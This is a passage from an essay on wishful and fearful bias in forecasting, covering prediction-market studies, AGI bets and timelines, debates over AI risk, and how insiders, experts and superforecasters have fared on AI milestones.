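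Professional forecasters who haven't bet on the outcome can be partisan too. Crane and Strumpf also cite a 2025 study by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, in which Republican-affiliated economists made higher and less accurate growth forecasts when a Republican was president.

### Goals and deadlines

Manifold's play-money markets tend to be too hopeful about users' own futures. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 of these personal markets, which asked questions such as whether a user would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices implied that 49.4% of the questions would resolve "yes", but only 45.0% did. That gap of 4.4 points compares with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. For personal markets with a final price between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 points.

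The optimistic bias appeared even in markets where the person with the goal never traded, usually within a day of opening. Markets on outside events mostly start at 50% and resolve "yes" less often than that. Other users sold those prices down but hardly did so for people's goals. The people with the goals supplied 38% of the price movement towards the correct answer, much of it at the last minute.

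The crowd may have wanted these people to succeed. Chen and colleagues found no overpricing when the question named something unwelcome, such as a relapse, which fits that explanation. But traders who knew only a stranger's plan could also have taken it too seriously, and that would explain the same finding, since people don't plan to relapse. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they treated this part as exploratory. Correcting later prices by the bias measured in earlier ones improved the forecasts by only 1.5%. The prices were poor mainly because they didn't distinguish the people who would succeed from those who wouldn't.

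On Metaculus, deadlines can produce a bias that looks like hope. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can end early only with a "yes". Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 30% and cares only 80% as much about a Brier score penalty at the deadline as about one that arrives soon. With penalties weighted this way, she minimises the expected total by publishing roughly 35%, so the score no longer rewards complete honesty. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that such preferences inflated forecasts on Metaculus, though a mental error about events with deadlines could produce the same pattern. The questions were mostly short-term, and according to the study, the effects should be larger on long-term ones, including forecasts of technological progress.

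### Betting on AGI

Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive by 2027. He defined it as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In the comments on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader offered him a bet in which he would win $3,000 if AGI arrived by 2027 and lose $1,000 if it didn't.

At 25%, the bet would break even on average, since a quarter of $3,000 equals three quarters of $1,000. Someone who honestly believed 25% could reasonably accept or decline, so declining would not show that he was exaggerating.

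The reader also wanted to settle the bet by whether employment in knowledge work was collapsing by the end of 2027. Alexander's forecast was about what AI could do. He had separately estimated how long employers would take to use it, giving a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of these jobs within three years of being able to. Another commenter multiplied the two figures and got about a 6% chance that AI would be doing half of these jobs by 2030. At 6%, Alexander would lose about $750 on average on the 3-to-1 bet, even with the later date. Other readers argued about whether plumbing is knowledge work and whether employment would fall at all.

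Distant bets also tie up money. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, gives the example of a trader who thinks a candidate has a 95% chance of winning in sixty days. After allowing for fees and what the money could earn elsewhere, this trader will pay only about 85 cents for a contract worth a dollar. The problem is far worse over ten years. If you could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents today, so even someone certain of AGI shouldn't pay more than 61 cents for a contract that pays a dollar then. A low price on such a contract may therefore reflect interest rates more than doubts about AI, unless the market pays interest on the stakes.

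The value of the bet also depends on what the winnings would buy. One commenter who offered a similar bet joked that the $1,000 prize might be worth less than ten bottlecaps by the time anyone won it. If Alexander thought that money would be a third as useful to him after AGI arrived, he would need odds of 9 to 1 to break even at a 25% chance of winning, and no odds would be enough if he thought it would be worthless.

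The doubter can avoid this problem by paying first, for instance by giving the believer $1,000 now in return for $1,333 plus interest if AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline. The believer can spend the money while it is still worth something. But the doubter has to trust the believer to repay it years later, and they still have to agree on what counts as AGI.

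## The charge in debates about AI timelines and AI risk

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One, the "heads in the sand" objection, was that thinking machines would be dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". Turing thought that few people would put it so openly but that most who considered the question were affected by it, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking highly. He saw no need to refute it and suggested consolation instead.

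Turing was accusing the doubters of wishcasting, half a century before the word existed. His own forecast overestimated how quickly computers would progress. He expected that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying a computer after five minutes of text conversation. No program managed this by 2000, although chatbots did in the 2020s.

People arguing about AI usually make the charge of wishcasting using other terms, such as "hype", "defence mechanism" or "motivated reasoning". They direct it at those who expect AGI soon or late, and at those who do or don't predict disaster.

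### Which way the wish points

Many people who expect AGI soon are afraid of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the AI Digest asked 421 people for forecasts about the coming year. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If feelings distorted these people's dates, they more likely made the error of fearcasting, or predicting what they feared.

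Even so, someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction can also see up to a 90% chance of something wonderful, and some of the 421 may have been looking forward to it. Anyone accusing them of wishcasting would need to ask whether a twenty-year delay in AGI would relieve or disappoint them.

People easily skip this step, as they did in one online argument. A critic pointed out that a writer who predicted AGI within a year or two had staked his reputation on it, and so had a personal interest in the trend continuing. Someone replied that the same writer desperately wanted AI progress to slow down or level off. Both could be right, since a person can want to win an argument and also want its conclusion to be false.

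### Money, abundance and long life

The most common accusation is that people predict AGI soon because they would profit from it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that firms building very large models constantly assert that AGI is near, and that this promise skews debates about how AI is affecting society. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* quotes an example from January 2025, when Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, stood beside President Trump to announce Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure project. Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" and called this "the beginning of our golden age". He had money at stake, expected wonderful results and gave no date that anyone could check.

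In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote with a co-author that Musk had painted "a rosy and likely unrealistic picture", and offered to bet $100,000 against him (Marcus, 2022). Other forecasters hope to gain more than money from AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, also predicts human-level AI by 2029, and he hopes to live until medicine can extend life indefinitely.

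A founder who exaggerates to raise money is making a strategic forecast, so critics have looked for signs of what the companies privately believe. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly projected revenue of $100 to 120 billion for 2029, less than half of Microsoft's revenue at the time. To some critics, this seemed low for a company that expected AGI by then. A defender suggested that investors wouldn't have believed a higher figure. If OpenAI does adjust its projections to suit investors, they are no better a guide to its private beliefs than its speeches are.

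Many people with nothing to sell also take AI seriously. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, complains that many sceptics treat everyone who disagrees with them as a self-interested liar. Luu denies having a financial motive and has criticised both sides. Luu found in 2022 that futurists' predictions, including Kurzweil's, were generally wrong, and has argued since 2015 that people underestimate how many jobs AI could take. Zitron, a writer who thinks AI is a financial bubble, has faced the same accusation of lying out of self-interest, because he charges readers for many of his posts.

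### Comfort in a distant date

Turing's objection has become more personal now that AI competes with programmers, translators and illustrators for work. If your income depends on a skill, you have a reason to hope that machines won't learn it. One commenter described popular arguments against AGI as the defence mechanisms of people who think their talents are irreplaceable.

Some forecasts on this side are very confident. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, saw "essentially no chance" of AGI in the next seven years. So low a probability requires strong evidence. Showing that the case for early AGI is weak isn't enough, because if the timing of AGI is unpredictable, nobody can rule out an early arrival.

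But Bouchard gave reasons, including that about three-quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up large language models will lead to AGI. Some of the best-known doubters also want AGI to exist. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, while working on a different approach that he hopes will. Someone who accuses him of wishcasting can't blame fear of AI, but might blame hope for his own approach, and an accuser can always find another motive in this way.

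### Doom and reassurance

The best argument that belief in doom is flattering is that people who think AI will destroy humanity unless a few people prevent it, and who count themselves among those few, can believe they have the most important job in the world. The belief may also bring funding and the company of people who agree. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar, writes that speculation about AI is partly driven by "opportunistic temptations" to exploit the turmoil around it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, a repost of an essay from the magazine Noema, asks who benefits from making people believe that AGI is coming. It argues that debates about extinction draw attention away from present harms, such as algorithms that control warehouse workers.

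A danger can be real even if working on it makes people feel important, as fighting fires can. Belief in AI risk is also unflattering to some of the people who hold it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told The New York Times in 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work.

Confidence that AI will be safe is easier to connect to a wish, since almost nobody wants AI to kill everyone. In January 2024 the AI researcher Nora Belrose said that alien minds were about as likely to arise in neural networks as a brain was to form from random particles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, replied that she was failing to imagine any mechanism except "the exact thing you hope for". He thought training a model to predict what nice people say wouldn't necessarily make it nice.

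This is very nearly an accusation of wishcasting, but the underlying disagreement is technical. One reader defended the hopeful view without relying on hope, arguing that people often learn to predict kind behaviour by becoming kind, and that training might favour the same result in a neural network. The reader thought Belrose was overconfident, but that Yudkowsky had taken ignorance of how training generalises to mean that every possible outcome was about equally likely. Experiments on how models generalise could help settle the disagreement.

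### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that several of her male colleagues expected technology to save them from death at about the time they would otherwise die. The writer Kevin Kelly turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die. Unlike most accusations about motive, this one can be tested by comparing the predicted dates with the predictors' ages.

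In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict a technology will arrive just before they expect to die. Of the 257 AI predictions in their database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Where they knew the forecaster's age, they compared the date with that person's life expectancy. The dates didn't cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths. More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates.

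The result counts against the idea that a wish to live just long enough to see AI shapes these predictions, but it doesn't rule out the influence of other wishes. Forecasters may pick a date 20 years away because they want attention, since that is close enough to interest an audience and too far away for anyone to check soon. They may also pick 20 because it is a round number and they don't know the answer.

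The test would be much less useful now, because a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who expect AGI in 2032 can both reasonably expect to live to see it.

### Insiders and outsiders

If money or enthusiasm inflates forecasts, we would expect people inside AI companies to predict faster progress than people outside. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes such a gap. Some leaders of the top AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years, while the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

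Much of this gap may have nothing to do with motive. The survey dates from 2023, and its median was 13 years earlier than the previous year's, so the same researchers might give a much earlier date today. Answers also depend on wording. The 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that could do every task. According to Sarma and colleagues, rephrasing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree sharply, which a shared financial interest can't explain.

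A fairer comparison puts the same question to everyone at the same time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) did this with 277 experts, 57 of them from industry, 58 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public. It asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. All the groups, including the experts from industry, gave similar answers. The superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI-discovered drugs, expecting them to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040. The experts expected 25% and the public 15%.

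These results weaken the claim that insiders exaggerate. But they don't rule out exaggeration by chief executives, who have far more at stake than ordinary employees and weren't answering anonymously alongside everyone else.

### Forecasts that came out too early

Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020. He has forecast full autonomy within about a year many times since 2015. Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias than a single miss, but hype, wishcasting and the planning fallacy explain them about equally well.

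In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was right about the direction of change, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories by December 2026, but his date was too early for the software industry as a whole. He may have wanted the prediction to be true, or assumed that other companies would change as quickly as his own.

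### Forecasts that came out too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and progress in technology. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

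The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, which is evidence against the possible criticism that they found slow progress comforting. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and hydrogen. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen, so a general belief that technology moves quickly can look like insight or wishful thinking depending on the field.

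The tournament's results do little to show who is right about long-term risk, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their risk estimates.

AI researchers haven't always predicted progress later than it came. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI's progress with researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones, from a survey taken six years before ChatGPT's release, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

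A recent case comes from mathematics. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. In June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. In August and September the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave AI a 10% chance of success by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

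On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's model, Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof made the Clay president's remark from 17 months earlier look wrong. It doesn't settle Hassabis's forecast, because he meant a different problem, reportedly the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids.

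Even so, the survey's question can hardly resolve as a "yes" for 2027. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, explained why to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which the institute's rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. A proof released in November 2026 can't qualify before November 2028. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A low number for 2027 may therefore reflect the waiting period rather than doubt about AI.

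Mayland also showed how to use a forecast from someone with a stake. He asked whether Hassabis was exaggerating and decided that the statement was still some evidence. His final forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median.

Other forecasts used different rules. On the play-money market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, traders put the chance at 31% in July 2025. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, from only 17 forecasters. Its rules required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end, so the proof may not count on Metaculus.

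### Why the errors don't reveal a motive

Method alone can produce a badly mistaken forecast. One analysis split the arrival of transformative AGI by 2043 into ten steps, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. A critic said the forecasters seemed to have started with the conclusion and worked backwards. But ten steps that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all succeeding, and at 58% each the chance is 0.4%. Someone who slightly underestimates every step will get a tiny number without wanting one. The forecasters warned that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives low odds.

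A better test of motive is to compare a group's errors on questions it feels differently about. The AI Digest's survey of 421 forecasters allows a rough version of this test. If dread had inflated their forecasts, they should have overestimated alarming developments. Instead, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They expected AI to score 62% on a set of cybersecurity problems, but it scored 82%.

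Participants in the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. People who fear AI might well want others to share their concern, so this error could be a wishcast, though Epoch AI suspected that many participants had simply picked a round number. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the survey doesn't support either side's claim that the other is deluded. However, it covers only one year, and most participants followed the AI Digest on social media or read its newsletter.

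### The bio anchors dispute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast known as "bio anchors". She estimated how much computing power training transformative AI would take, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and then projected when somebody could afford it. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and both dates now look late to many people who expect AGI soon.

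One critic, without accusing Cotra of dishonesty, suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, because an earlier date would have sounded absurd. Cotra had said that her 2022 revision came largely from further thought and conversations, not from events, and it moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI in another report for Open Philanthropy, also revised his figure in the direction that opinion was moving.

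A defender of the forecast had considered this explanation and become less convinced by it. Cotra's biggest mistake was underestimating how quickly researchers would learn to get the same results from less computing power. She had taken her figure from the only existing study of the subject, and although she rounded it down, rounding it up would still have given a date much too late. The critic replied that Cotra's revision had involved about five changes, none of which simply raised that figure, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 by making other reasonable choices.

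Another reader had assumed that forecasts like this one predicted AGI too early because people want to live to see it. After reading about the mistake, this reader decided that the bias had been toward dates that were too late.

Social pressure can bias a forecast separately from any wish about AI. Someone who would love AGI to arrive in 2030 might still say 2050 to avoid looking foolish, and might come to believe it. To show that this happened to Cotra, a critic would need early drafts or private estimates showing that she moved the date before publishing it. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since she later came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey.
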